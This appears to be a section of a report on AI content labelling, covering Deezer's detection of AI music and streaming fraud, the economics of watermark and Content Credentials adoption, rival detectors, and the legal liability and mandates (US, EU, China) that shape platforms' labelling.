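Deezer, a French music streaming service, has gone much further. It has detected AI-generated music since early 2025 and labelled it since that June. It also leaves these tracks out of its recommendations and the playlists its editors compile. Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). It planned to let users remove AI music from their search results as well before the end of the year.

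Deezer's business model gives it less to lose and more to gain from labelling. Rijo (2026) reported in *Deezer direct revenue gains 7% as partner subscribers drop 17%* that the company earned €94.1 million in direct revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but only €6.4 million from advertising and other sources. Subscribers pay the same fee whether they play ten songs or a thousand, so Deezer loses almost nothing if a label makes someone skip a track. On a platform funded by advertising, each skipped video could mean one fewer ad shown.

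Deezer also has to deal with fraud. Streaming services generally divide a pool of royalties according to each track's number of plays. A fraudster can generate thousands of songs, upload them and have bots play them to collect a share of the pool. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, but Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

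If AI tracks made up 2% of the streams on a service and 85% of those streams were fake, fraudsters would collect €1.7 million from a €100 million royalty pool. Most of that would come from honest musicians and record companies, since the service pays out the same total either way. Deezer depends on those companies for its music, so it has good reason to protect their share. It pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

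Deezer also has to store the tracks. AI music made up more than half of its daily uploads for the first time in July 2026, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). Deezer announced at the same time that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months.

*Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms* (Terroy, 2026) reports that Deezer also licenses its detection technology to others in the music industry, including the French royalty agency Sacem. The free version lets users of about 20 streaming services check their playlists, and it advertises Deezer to its competitors' customers. The 85% figure comes from Deezer, and because the company sells the detector, it benefits when people think AI fraud is a serious problem. But it has also acted on its findings by removing the tracks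 from its recommendations.

Fraud gives Deezer a stronger reason to detect AI music than to label it, because a service could withhold royalties from fake streams without telling listeners anything. Deezer seems to believe that labels will also help it compete for subscribers.

### Could labels bring in business?

Many people say they want labels. In Deezer's latest survey, which Ipsos conducted with 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% agreed that services should clearly label AI music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Among people who use streaming services, 72% wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated music. Sherlock Comms cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 76% of US adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI content from human work, but only 12% were very confident that they could.

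People who want AI content labelled don't necessarily want to avoid it. In Deezer's survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier, and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Many people also don't realise they already listen to it. About three quarters of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track.

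None of this shows that people would change services to get labels. Deezer's direct revenue grew by 7% in the third quarter of 2026, while the number of subscribers who came through its partners fell by 17%. Many things other than AI labels could have caused both changes, so Deezer's results don't answer the question either.

Advertisers might plausibly prefer a platform with labels, because they don't want their brands next to fakes. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Madio and Quinn in which stricter moderation can please advertisers, although users may then see more ads. The model covers moderation in general, not labelling specifically. Advertisers also seem reluctant to label their own material, since Resemble AI's study of Facebook and Instagram ads found almost no disclosure.

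Labels might still become more valuable as AI content spreads. Wessel suggests that a flood of cheaply made AI posts could make human work stand out, and a platform that could reliably identify human work would have something to sell. But people would need time to learn to trust the labels, and it would be hard to show that any new subscriber came because of them. A fall in likes shows up within days, so a company that judges new features by short experiments could easily notice that loss and miss any revenue the labels might eventually bring in.

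## Does each company wait for the others?

Platforms such as Instagram gain little from reading provenance signals if few AI generators add them, and the companies behind those generators gain little from adding signals that few platforms read. Each company could therefore have a sensible reason to wait for the others, and adoption could stay low even if every company would be better off with all of them taking part.

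### Four steps in a row

Suppose providers mark 80% of AI files, and 70% of those marks survive until a platform checks for them. The platform reads 80% of the surviving marks and puts 60% of the resulting labels where users will see them. The share of AI files with a visible label is then

$$0.8\times 0.7\times 0.8\times 0.6\approx 0.27.$$

Each step works more often than not, yet users see a label on only about 27% of AI content. Perfecting any one step would raise that figure, but not by much:

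| Change | AI files with a visible label |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Providers mark every file | 34% |
| Every mark survives | 38% |
| The platform reads every surviving mark | 34% |
| The platform shows every label in plain view | 45% |

The platform controls both reading and display, so it could double the share to about 56% without anyone's help. To go further, it needs providers to mark more files, and it needs editing apps and other platforms to stop removing the marks.

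The same work also helps more once other companies have done theirs. With these numbers, perfect reading adds about 7 percentage points. If providers marked only 20% of files, it would add less than 2 points and take the platform just as much work. A platform's managers could reasonably postpone the project until providers mark more files, and a provider's managers could reasonably postpone marking until more platforms read the marks.

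Files also vary widely around the averages. A picture posted straight from ChatGPT may pass every step, while one from an open model fails at the first step. People who want to deceive can choose their generator, so the share for deceptive content would probably be well below 27%.

### Why nobody might go first

Economists call it a network effect when a tool becomes more valuable to one user as others adopt it. A simple game shows how this can hold a market back. Twelve companies are deciding whether to adopt a standard. An adopter pays 10 a year and gains 2 a year for each other company that adopts, while a company that stays out pays and gains nothing. With *n* other adopters, joining is worth

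$$2n-10,$$

so a company joins only if more than five others have.

If no company has adopted, the first to do so loses 10, so none does. If all twelve have adopted, each gains 22 and pays 10, for a net gain of 12, and has no reason to leave. Both outcomes are stable because no company can do better by changing its decision alone, although all twelve prefer full adoption. A few enthusiasts aren't enough to bring that about. Four adopters would have three partners each, lose 4 a year, and eventually give up. But once seven have joined, each makes 2 a year, and the other five want to join.

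A market can get past that point in several ways. Free software could lower the cost of adopting. If it were 3 instead of 10, three companies could start together and each come out ahead. Companies can also agree to adopt if enough others do, and they can negotiate this through an industry body. A government can fine companies that don't adopt.

One very large company could also lead the rest of the market to adopt if its adoption is worth as much to the others as adoption by six ordinary companies. Browser makers pushed websites towards HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, in much the same way. AI generation is concentrated enough for something like this to work. Susser and colleagues argue that persuading a few major providers would put watermarks on a significant fraction of all AI content.

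However, the game leaves out the business that a provider might lose to rivals by marking its output, a risk that OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users suggested. Suppose each provider that marks its output sends business worth 3 to a competitor that doesn't. Staying out is then worth 3*n*, which is always more than 2*n* − 10, and the last holdout does best. Full adoption would no longer be stable, even if the market reached it.

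That may describe part of the real market. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that the makers of many AI image tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards. Network effects might lead the big platforms and providers to adopt a common standard without persuading a small company whose customers want unmarked pictures.

### Separate watermarks, separate detectors

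A common standard saves companies a lot of duplicated work. If ten generators each made a separate arrangement with each of five platforms, that would take 50 arrangements. With a standard, each of the 15 companies only has to support it once. Watermarks mostly don't work this way, but Content Credentials roughly do, since anyone can read a manifest with the public specification and the trust list.

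Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025), in *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, complained that companies had built detectors for their own models, so people had to juggle several tools. A year later there were more tools to juggle. Over the summer of 2026, Meta and TikTok introduced public checkers of their own, according to a survey by EBU (2026), the alliance of European public broadcasters. By November, someone with a suspicious picture could try at least four:

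| Public checker | Whose output it recognises | Signals it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and Apple | SynthID |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI | SynthID and Content Credentials |
| Meta's checker | Meta | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark |
| TikTok's checker | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Content Credentials and invisible watermarks |

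If all four found nothing, the picture could still have come from one of the many other generators.

Two companies can use the same watermarking technology without being able to read each other's watermarks. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, but in July the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, still recognised only content from Google's own tools. Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, explained in *Warning* that anyone checking a ChatGPT image had to use OpenAI's website instead. He also found that when he uploaded a second file in a chat, Gemini kept repeating its result for the first. Google fixed this within the month, but a platform that relied on another company's checker would have to wait for such repairs.

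Running many detectors also produces more false flags. If each detector wrongly flags one unmarked image in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, a platform that runs ten of them will wrongly flag about one in a hundred. To get back to one in a thousand overall, the platform would need each detector to be strict enough to wrongly flag only about one in ten thousand, and stricter detectors would miss more marked images.

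A platform has far too many uploads to use the free checkers. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's terms ban bulk checking by software. But both companies offer alternatives. OpenAI opened its checker to other companies' software in July 2026, and larger users can apply for higher limits. Google sells businesses a detection service that, according to InfoQ (2026), analyses traces in the pixels and can spot images from other popular models as well as Google's own.

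These services make it hard to argue that platforms have no access to detection, but platforms may still not want to use them. Instagram would have to send its users' photos to a competitor, pay for the checks and trust that competitor to keep the service running. According to InfoQ, Google does not keep the images it processes. That addresses the objection to sharing photos, but Instagram would still depend on Google for the service.

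### A detector helps evaders too

An honest user checks a picture with a detector once, but someone who wants to hide the use of AI can crop the picture or add some noise and try again until the detector finds nothing, learning from each result which edits work. As Susser and colleagues recount, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya named this the "detection dilemma" in 2021: the more people can use a detector, the less effective it becomes.

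Google's portal shows how a company can try to manage the dilemma. Anyone who signs in can use it, but Google limits daily use and, Rijo reports, keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. Those signatures could help Google notice someone testing dozens of slightly different copies.

Google could avoid the limits by giving platforms the detection software to run themselves. But most AI watermarks use the same key for generation and detection, so anyone who has the detector can also add the watermark. Susser and colleagues warn that this allows forgery. Researchers are working on watermarks that outsiders could check but not forge, although theoretical results suggest that these will be easier to remove.

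Content Credentials avoid the forgery problem because the public key that checks a signature can't create one. But an evader can defeat them without a detector by deleting the metadata. They are therefore the signal companies can share most freely but also the easiest to remove, while sharing the more durable signal is risky.

Labels leak information in the same way. Someone can post a picture from a throwaway account, see whether TikTok labels it, and edit it until the label no longer appears. A platform could prevent this only by keeping its results to itself, which would make them useless to the public.

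How much this matters depends on who is trying to evade detection. Determined people already have other ways to do it. Indicator noted in May 2026 that some websites claim to remove SynthID watermarks, and the EBU found that Google's detector missed an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. Most people who share AI pictures won't go to that trouble. Susser and colleagues add that even skilled attackers would find it hard to remove watermarks from large volumes of content.

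The dilemma is a good reason to limit what anonymous users can do with a detector, but a weaker reason for a provider to refuse access to a few large platforms, which it can vet and bind by contract. Evaders would learn little from a private arrangement between, say, Google and Meta beyond what they can already learn from the labels.

### Moves toward common tools in 2026

Google began building an alliance around SynthID in 2025, with the chipmaker Nvidia as its first industry partner. OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs joined in May 2026. In announcing the new partners, Google (2026) acknowledged that detection "only works at scale if more partners decide to watermark" their content, so the company that went first still depends on others to follow.

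OpenAI also had its generator certified as conforming to the C2PA standard, to give platforms a trusted way to read and pass on its manifests. In July it extended SynthID to audio.

A shared detector took longer than a shared watermark. Google opened its portal to the public on 6 October, almost five months after OpenAI signed up. At that point it covered Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, but not ElevenLabs. Even so, people could now check files from the two best-known image generators on one website. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* still describes the check inside Gemini, Search and Chrome as a check for content from Google's own AI, so these more convenient tools may not yet cover the partners' content.

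Apple joined in November. Since iOS 27.2, it has added SynthID to images that people make or edit with some of its AI tools. But the iPhone has no function for reading the watermark, according to WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026). Apple's support page sends people to Google's website instead, according to 凤凰网's *肉眼不可见：苹果iOS 27.2新增隐形水印，AI生图/修图均有迹可查* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Among platforms, TikTok made the clearest commitment to a common standard. It was the first social media platform to use Content Credentials, and in July 2026 it announced it was joining C2PA's steering committee. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-made. That total includes labels that creators added themselves, so it doesn't show how often TikTok read another company's signal.

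A seat on the committee is weak evidence of adoption. Google and Meta already had seats when their platforms failed The Washington Post's test, and TikTok missed both of OpenAI's signed files two months after joining.

Phone makers disagree about how to identify real photographs. Google's Pixel 10 attaches Content Credentials to every photo taken with the built-in camera app, and 9to5Google reported in May 2026 that Google was extending this to video on the Pixel 8 and later models. Search Engine Journal reported that Instagram would start labelling such photos and videos as captured by a camera. That would give camera makers a reason to sign files and Instagram a reason to read them, the kind of mutual benefit the adoption game assumes.

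Apple has built a separate system. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA-based methods attach provenance data only after the phone has captured and processed the picture, so an attacker who interferes before then can get a false image signed, and viewers cannot tell. Apple also warns that the data can tie a photo to a particular device or person, which could endanger a photographer.

Apple's alternative, Apple Reference Image, is an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The image sensor signs the pixels as it captures them. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the photo, so the photo must have been taken between the two. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into a viewable image without Apple being able to see it. If someone creates a fraudulent image anyway, Apple can revoke it without revealing who took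 it.

Apple's system addresses weaknesses in C2PA, including the privacy problem that WITNESS raised, but it also splits the market. A platform that wanted to recognise verified photos from both new iPhones and Pixels would probably have to support two systems, and the iPhone is too popular to ignore. Better technology can therefore delay a common standard, because companies that haven't yet chosen a system may wait to see which one most others adopt.

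Companies moved much closer together in 2026, and some of this looks like a growing network effect. But European law also explains part of it, including OpenAI's extension to text. The timing alone doesn't show which companies joined because others had and which were preparing for the same legal deadline.

### When there was nobody to wait for

Google and Meta often failed to label their own generators' output in Indicator's audit of October 2025. Each company owns both a generator and a platform, so they should have had the least trouble if waiting for each other were the main obstacle.

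This is hard to reconcile with the adoption game. Susser and colleagues expect companies in this position to embrace watermarks because they will want data on how people use their tools. But that only gives a company a reason to read its own watermarks, and it can collect the data without showing users anything.

Low priority or slow engineering explains the failures of 2025 better than waiting does. A defender of the waiting explanation could reply that a label that covers only one company's output has little value, and that viewers might even assume everything without a label was real. But both companies already had AI labels in their apps and could have applied them to their own output with little extra work. Perhaps the team that built the generator and the team that ran the platform were waiting for each other, but their shared management could have told them to proceed. No one has that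 authority over rival companies.

The idea that each company waits for the others fits 2026 somewhat better. In the September audit, every file the platforms missed came from another company's generator. This is what one would expect if the platforms had fixed the problems they controlled but were still struggling with those that involved other companies.

But the platforms could also have avoided many of the remaining failures without anyone else's help. They left 23 of the 59 test uploads unlabelled. Ten of those carried valid Content Credentials, so the generator had already marked them and the platform could have read the credentials using public information. Five came from Luma, which hadn't added any machine-readable mark. The other eight carried some other signal, such as ordinary metadata or a watermark, which the platform may have needed another company's help to read. Waiting for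 others could therefore explain at most 13 of the 23 failures, and probably fewer, since ordinary metadata is easy to read.

The waiting explanation is most convincing for preserving signals after upload. Instagram can read a manifest and then discard it without making its own label any worse. If it kept the manifest, it would have to add the extra signatures and take on the privacy risk, while most of the benefit would go to whichever platform received the file next. Each platform would therefore gain mainly from signals that others preserved, which may be why preservation has improved least.

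## Does legal liability discourage adoption?

A company that decides not to wait for other platforms still needs its lawyers to approve its labelling plan. The lawyers may worry that someone will sue over a wrong label, that scanning uploads will turn up illegal content the company must then deal with, or that regulators will hold the company to its promises about accuracy. Companies rarely publish their legal advice, so outsiders can't tell how often these worries have stopped a project, but they can check whether the law and court cases justify the worries.

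### Whose words are on the label?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Courts cannot treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe, the mayor can sue the user but generally not Facebook, even if the mayor told Facebook the video was fake.

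Labels differ from user posts because the platform writes them. The statute defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it (quoted in X Corp., 2026, a court brief about a California deepfake law). When Instagram labels a user's photograph "AI-generated", it is the provider of the label, though not of the photograph. Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes a company's own speech as an exception to its usual immunity. Lawfare, a legal publication, raises a similar question about Grok, the chatbot built into X, because users ask it whether videos on X are real.

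Section 230 separately protects platforms that restrict access to material in good faith, and US courts have usually dismissed users' suits over removed posts. A platform may therefore take less legal risk by hiding a genuine photo than by leaving it up with a wrong label. Under Meta's December rules, the decision to stop recommending a post probably has firmer legal protection than the wording of a label.

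### Can a wrong label be defamatory?

A platform that loses Section 230's protection can still win a defamation suit. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, the plaintiff must show a false and defamatory statement of fact that reached a third party, as well as fault and damages. An opinion isn't enough, and courts have had to decide whether similar labels are statements of fact or opinion.

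John Stossel, a television journalist, sued Facebook over the fact-check labels "missing context" and "partly false" on two of his videos about climate change and forest fires. A judge dismissed the case in 2022 because the labels reflected the reviewers' subjective judgment. The "missing context" label also linked to an article that explained the reasons for it. Eric Goldman's blog post *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations* (2022) adds that Stossel faced a bill of tens of thousands of dollars under a California law that discourages suits over public debate.

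The security company Malwarebytes did less well. A competitor, Enigma, sued it for false advertising because its software had called Enigma's programs "malicious" and "threats". In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these words were closer to statements of fact than to opinions, though it treated "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, warns that security companies might become more cautious about flagging real threats, and that the reasoning could spread to defamation, which also requires a false statement.

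The label "AI-generated" seems closer to "malicious" than to "partly false", because a generator either made the picture or didn't, and the platform presents itself as able to tell. But Enigma was suing a direct competitor, and a photographer on Instagram doesn't compete with the platform. The court also ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume that Enigma's factual allegations were true.

The photographer would also have to show harm to their reputation. Using AI isn't shameful in most settings, though the label could damage someone who sells work as AI-free. A private individual usually has to prove that the platform was careless, while a public figure has to prove that it knew the label was false or seriously doubted it was true. That would be hard to show against a platform with a carefully tested detector and a working appeals process. The platform would be in a weaker position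 if it kept the label after the photographer sent in the original camera file.

Careful wording reduces the risk further. For example, the label "Content Credentials list ChatGPT as the source" is true whenever the credentials list ChatGPT. However, explaining the basis for a label isn't a complete defence. Malwarebytes argued that it had disclosed its criteria clearly enough to avoid misleading people, but the court disagreed, according to *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024), on Tushnet's blog. Enigma had alleged that it received hundreds of complaints from its users.

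Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks explanations attract lawsuits against platforms, and that even the suits platforms win push them towards less specific wording. This could be one reason for the change to a label as vague as "AI info", although the photographers' complaints are enough to explain it.

Suppose a platform wrongly labels 9,000 human posts a day, as in the earlier example of a classifier with 99% precision. That is about 3.3 million wrong labels a year. If one in a million led to a lawsuit that cost $200,000 to defend, the platform would spend about $660,000 a year. The lawsuit rate and defense cost are guesses, but even a bill a hundred times larger would be a small expense for a company of Meta's size. A small platform would face fewer suits, but a single one could hurt it badly.

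Platforms' legal defence costs may be rising. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company that loses its Section 230 argument in a trial court can't appeal that decision immediately. Cope (2026) criticises the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms ... to Fight Lengthy and Costly Lawsuits*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The ruling makes suits over users' posts more expensive whether or not the posts are labelled, so it gives platforms no particular reason to avoid labels.

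### A user who won

No US or European court seems to have held a platform liable for a wrong AI label. The nearest American suits are about false statements by chatbots, which were much more damaging than a mistaken "AI info" label. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a man whom an AI system wrongly identified as taking part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He and the company settled four months after he sued. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel company, sued after an AI platform falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. Its complaint says that customers left as a result.

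The clearest case about a platform flagging content as AI-generated comes from China. A user named Tang posted a 200-word comment about summer jobs and learning to drive. The platform judged the comment to be unlabelled AI content, hid it and banned him for a day. Tang said he had written it himself and sued for breach of contract.

The Beijing Internet Court accepted that the platform's terms of service allowed it to check for AI content. It also said that users should normally offer some evidence of their own work, such as a draft. But Tang had written his comment on the spot, so he had no drafts, and the platform controlled the algorithm that had flagged his comment. The company submitted the algorithm's official registration but couldn't adequately explain the result. Its human reviewers had looked for strong signs of human emotion, a test the court found unscientific. The court ordered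 the platform to restore the comment and delete the violation from its records.

China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* notes that cases like this one guide Chinese courts but don't bind them. More such claims seem likely in China, where people have faced academic penalties or lost access to online services after detectors misjudged their work, according to OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work, Causing Academic and Personal Harm* (2026).

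Tang won because the platform hid his comment and suspended his account without a good explanation. He would have had much less to sue over if the platform had instead applied a label that he could remove himself, like most of YouTube's. The ruling also shows that relying on a classifier nobody can explain is legally risky, whereas a platform that acts on a signed manifest can show a court the signature.

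### Does looking create knowledge?

Moderation once made American platforms more vulnerable to lawsuits. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, in part to reverse that result. The law's main protection doesn't depend on what a platform knows.

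Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property. A separate federal law of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. But that duty begins when the victim makes a request, not when an AI detector flags the image.

Knowledge matters more in the EU. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on platforms, exempts a hosting service from liability for users' content if it doesn't actually know that the content is illegal. To avoid damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it keeps the exemption only if it promptly removes or blocks the content. The knowledge has to concern particular items, so a platform doesn't lose the exemption merely because it knows some users post illegal fakes.

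A provenance check rarely gives a platform that kind of knowledge, because it shows how someone made a file, and making a picture with AI is usually legal. Under Article 7 of the DSA, a service also doesn't lose its exemption solely because it searches for illegal content carefully and in good faith, or takes the steps it needs to comply with EU law. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2021 that YouTube's software for finding copyright infringement didn't by itself give YouTube knowledge of what was in its users' videos.

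Article 7 of the DSA doesn't protect a platform that finds something clearly illegal and leaves it up. Its wording also doesn't quite fit AI labelling, which mostly identifies lawful content. A very large platform could argue that the article covers its labelling because it labels AI content to meet its DSA duty to reduce risks to society. A smaller platform doesn't have that duty, so it would have to rely on the rest of the article.

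The worry is most plausible for deepfakes. If a detector shows that a video of a politician confessing to a crime is fake, the platform may have reason to think the video is defamatory. The EU's AI Act now requires some people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, so a platform that detects an undisclosed one may also have learned of a breach of the law. But Rijsbosch and colleagues cite legal scholars who think this breach is unlikely to oblige platforms to remove the post. The disclosure duty also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, who post much of the content on social media.

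The platform could also add a label when a disclosure is missing. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, describes labelling as the DSA's main remedy for a deepfake that is deceptive but otherwise lawful. The hosting exemption wouldn't cover the label, since it applies only to information that users provide. If the label were wrong, the platform would therefore have to defend itself under national law, much as it would in the United States.

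### Is it illegal to strip metadata?

A platform that discards manifests might also seem to risk liability under Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act, which restricts the removal of "copyright management information", such as a work's title, its author's name and the terms for using it. Section 230 offers no defence, because it doesn't limit intellectual property law. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, which would be ruinous for a platform that processes millions of photos a day.

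But the person suing has to prove that the company removed the information intentionally and without permission. They must also prove that the company knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that doing so would cause, help or hide copyright infringement.

In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software estate agents used for property listings. The software made smaller copies of photos and dropped their metadata, much as social media platforms do. The Ninth Circuit ruled for CoreLogic. The photographers had shown that missing metadata might help someone get away with copying, but they had no evidence, such as a pattern of past infringement, that CoreLogic knew or should have known this was likely.

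Section 1202 is even less help in preserving AI signals. A picture made entirely by AI has no copyright under US law, so removing ChatGPT's manifest from it wouldn't conceal any infringement of that picture. The section is more likely to protect a photographer's Content Credentials, because they can include a name and licence terms. If a platform had repeatedly seen people steal photos after it removed such credentials, the photographer might have a case. Otherwise, the law gives platforms little reason to change how they process uploads.

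### Promises about accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken action against the vendor of a detector rather than a platform that used it. The FTC (2025) says in an analysis of its complaint that the vendor, Workado, claimed its text detector was over 98% accurate. Independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance, according to the National Law Review. Workado advertised the model as developed with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained it to classify only academic writing effectively.

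The FTC says its final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. These terms restrict its advertising but don't stop it from selling a detector.

The FTC relied on a general ban on deceptive business practices, so it could presumably bring a similar case against a platform. But a platform can label posts without advertising an accuracy rate, and Meta already admits that its systems make mistakes. The same ban could apply to a platform that promises to label AI content and then misses most of it. The risk of an FTC case therefore gives platforms a reason to make modest promises, and perhaps to improve their detectors, but not to avoid labelling.

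### Doing nothing is usually safe

In 2024 California passed AB 2655, which sought to make platforms legally responsible for missing labels. It would have required large platforms to block some deceptive election content and label other content as inauthentic, fake or false, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024). Platforms would have had to add a label within 72 hours of a user's report, but only if they knew that the content met the law's definition or recklessly ignored the possibility.

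X Corp. objected that candidates and officials could sue a platform for labelling too little, but nobody could use the law to challenge a wrong label. It argued that platforms would label too much to stay safe. X was a party to the case, but its reading of the incentives is sensible. The law would have reversed the incentives under Section 230, where a missing label carries almost no risk and a wrong one carries some.

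In August 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento ruled that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars California from enforcing the law against X and Rumble, a video platform, but does not decide their free-speech arguments. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that nine days later the same judge struck down a companion law, which targeted people who share election deepfakes, on free-speech grounds. California appealed the AB 2655 ruling, and X's lawyers at Cahill (2026) filed their response in March.

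If the ruling survives, other states will find it hard to require platforms to label users' posts. A platform's lawyers could then accurately advise that leaving a fake unlabelled is slightly safer than labelling it. That slight difference may be enough to dissuade a manager who already sees labels as a low priority from adopting them.

Companies that own generators may face an additional risk. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a court found it plausible that content made with Meta's AI tools was Meta's own creation, a conclusion that Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) calls unprecedented. If other courts agree, Section 230 may not protect Meta when such content harms someone, and a "Made with Meta AI" label would help the victim identify the tool. Yet in the September audit, platforms labelled their own generators' output more reliably than other content, even though fear of liability should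 make them especially reluctant to label it.

Platforms have some legal reason to fear a lawsuit over a wrong label, mainly when they state a classifier's guess as a fact. They have much less reason to fear liability from scanning, since that fear has a narrow legal basis in the EU and almost none in the United States. Neither fear explains why platforms missed ten uploads with valid Content Credentials in September. A label that named the signer would have been true, and reading the credentials wouldn't have revealed anything illegal. The platforms' immunity is a better explanation, because missing those files had no legal consequence in the United States.

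## Do legal mandates make platforms adopt?

In the United States, a missing label rarely has legal consequences, but some other governments now require labels. China has required platforms to label AI content since September 2025. The European Union's marking rules took effect in August 2026, but they mainly apply to companies that provide AI generators, and a platform that ignores the marks doesn't violate those rules.

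| Rules | Whom they bind | What a platform must do with users' posts | Start | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Generators, platforms, app stores and users | Read marks, label AI content, keep the marks | 1 September 2025 | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000); criminal liability in serious cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generators; professional users | Nothing | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
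| EU Digital Services Act, Article 35 | Platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU | Reduce risks to society, possibly with labels | August 2023 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large generators, then large platforms | Read, show and keep provenance data | 2 August 2026 for generators; 1 January 2027 for platforms | $5,000 per violation per day |
| India's amended IT rules | Platforms and generators | Ask users to declare AI, check, and label | 20 February 2026 | Loss of immunity for users' posts |
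| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI companies | Nothing | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |

### China's rules for platforms

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released its labelling measures and a mandatory technical standard in March 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. They require AI content to carry both a visible label and a hidden mark. Xiong writes in *The Label Mandate* that the label on a picture must fill at least 5% of the picture's height. The hidden mark contains the name of the generator's provider and a unique number for the file.

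A platform must check each upload, and its label depends on the evidence it finds:

1. If the metadata states that AI made the file, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
2. If the metadata has no such mark but the user declares the use of AI, the label reads that the content may be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

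In each case the platform also adds its own name and a content number to the metadata. The rules therefore cover every step that a platform controls, including keeping the signal in the file, the step Western platforms have neglected most. The third label lets a platform act on a classifier's result without presenting a guess as a fact.

*China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the example of Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou. In August 2025 he posted an AI video of his "new Maybach", and old friends rang to ask for loans. He owned a van worth less than a tenth as much. Had he posted the video a month later, the rules would have required him to declare that AI made it.

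Platforms responded quickly. *China*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, reports that Tencent, Weibo, RedNote and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had already taken steps in the week the rules began. Weibo let users report unlabelled AI content, and RedNote reserved the right to label posts whose authors had declared nothing, according to a news report reposted by UNDEF, an Argentine defence university. The law is very probably the reason, since these competitors made similar changes around the same legal deadline.

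It is harder to tell how well the labels work. The authorities have announced some very large enforcement figures:

| Reported in 2026 | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| February | Penalties for 13,421 accounts and removal of over 543,000 items | Unlabelled AI content |
| April | Warnings and correction orders for three ByteDance services | Poor labelling by the services themselves |
| Early May | Removal of over 98,000 accounts | Unlabelled AI content |
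| Mid-May | Removal of over 520,000 short videos and penalties for over 68,000 accounts since January | Fake or misleading short videos of all kinds |
| September | Action against over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps | AI misuse of all kinds |

The February figures come from TechNode (2026), a news site that covers Chinese technology. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called the February action the first major enforcement the regulator had disclosed under the rules. The mid-May figures come from Yicai Global (2026). The other two totals come from AI-written OECD summaries of news reports, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) and *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

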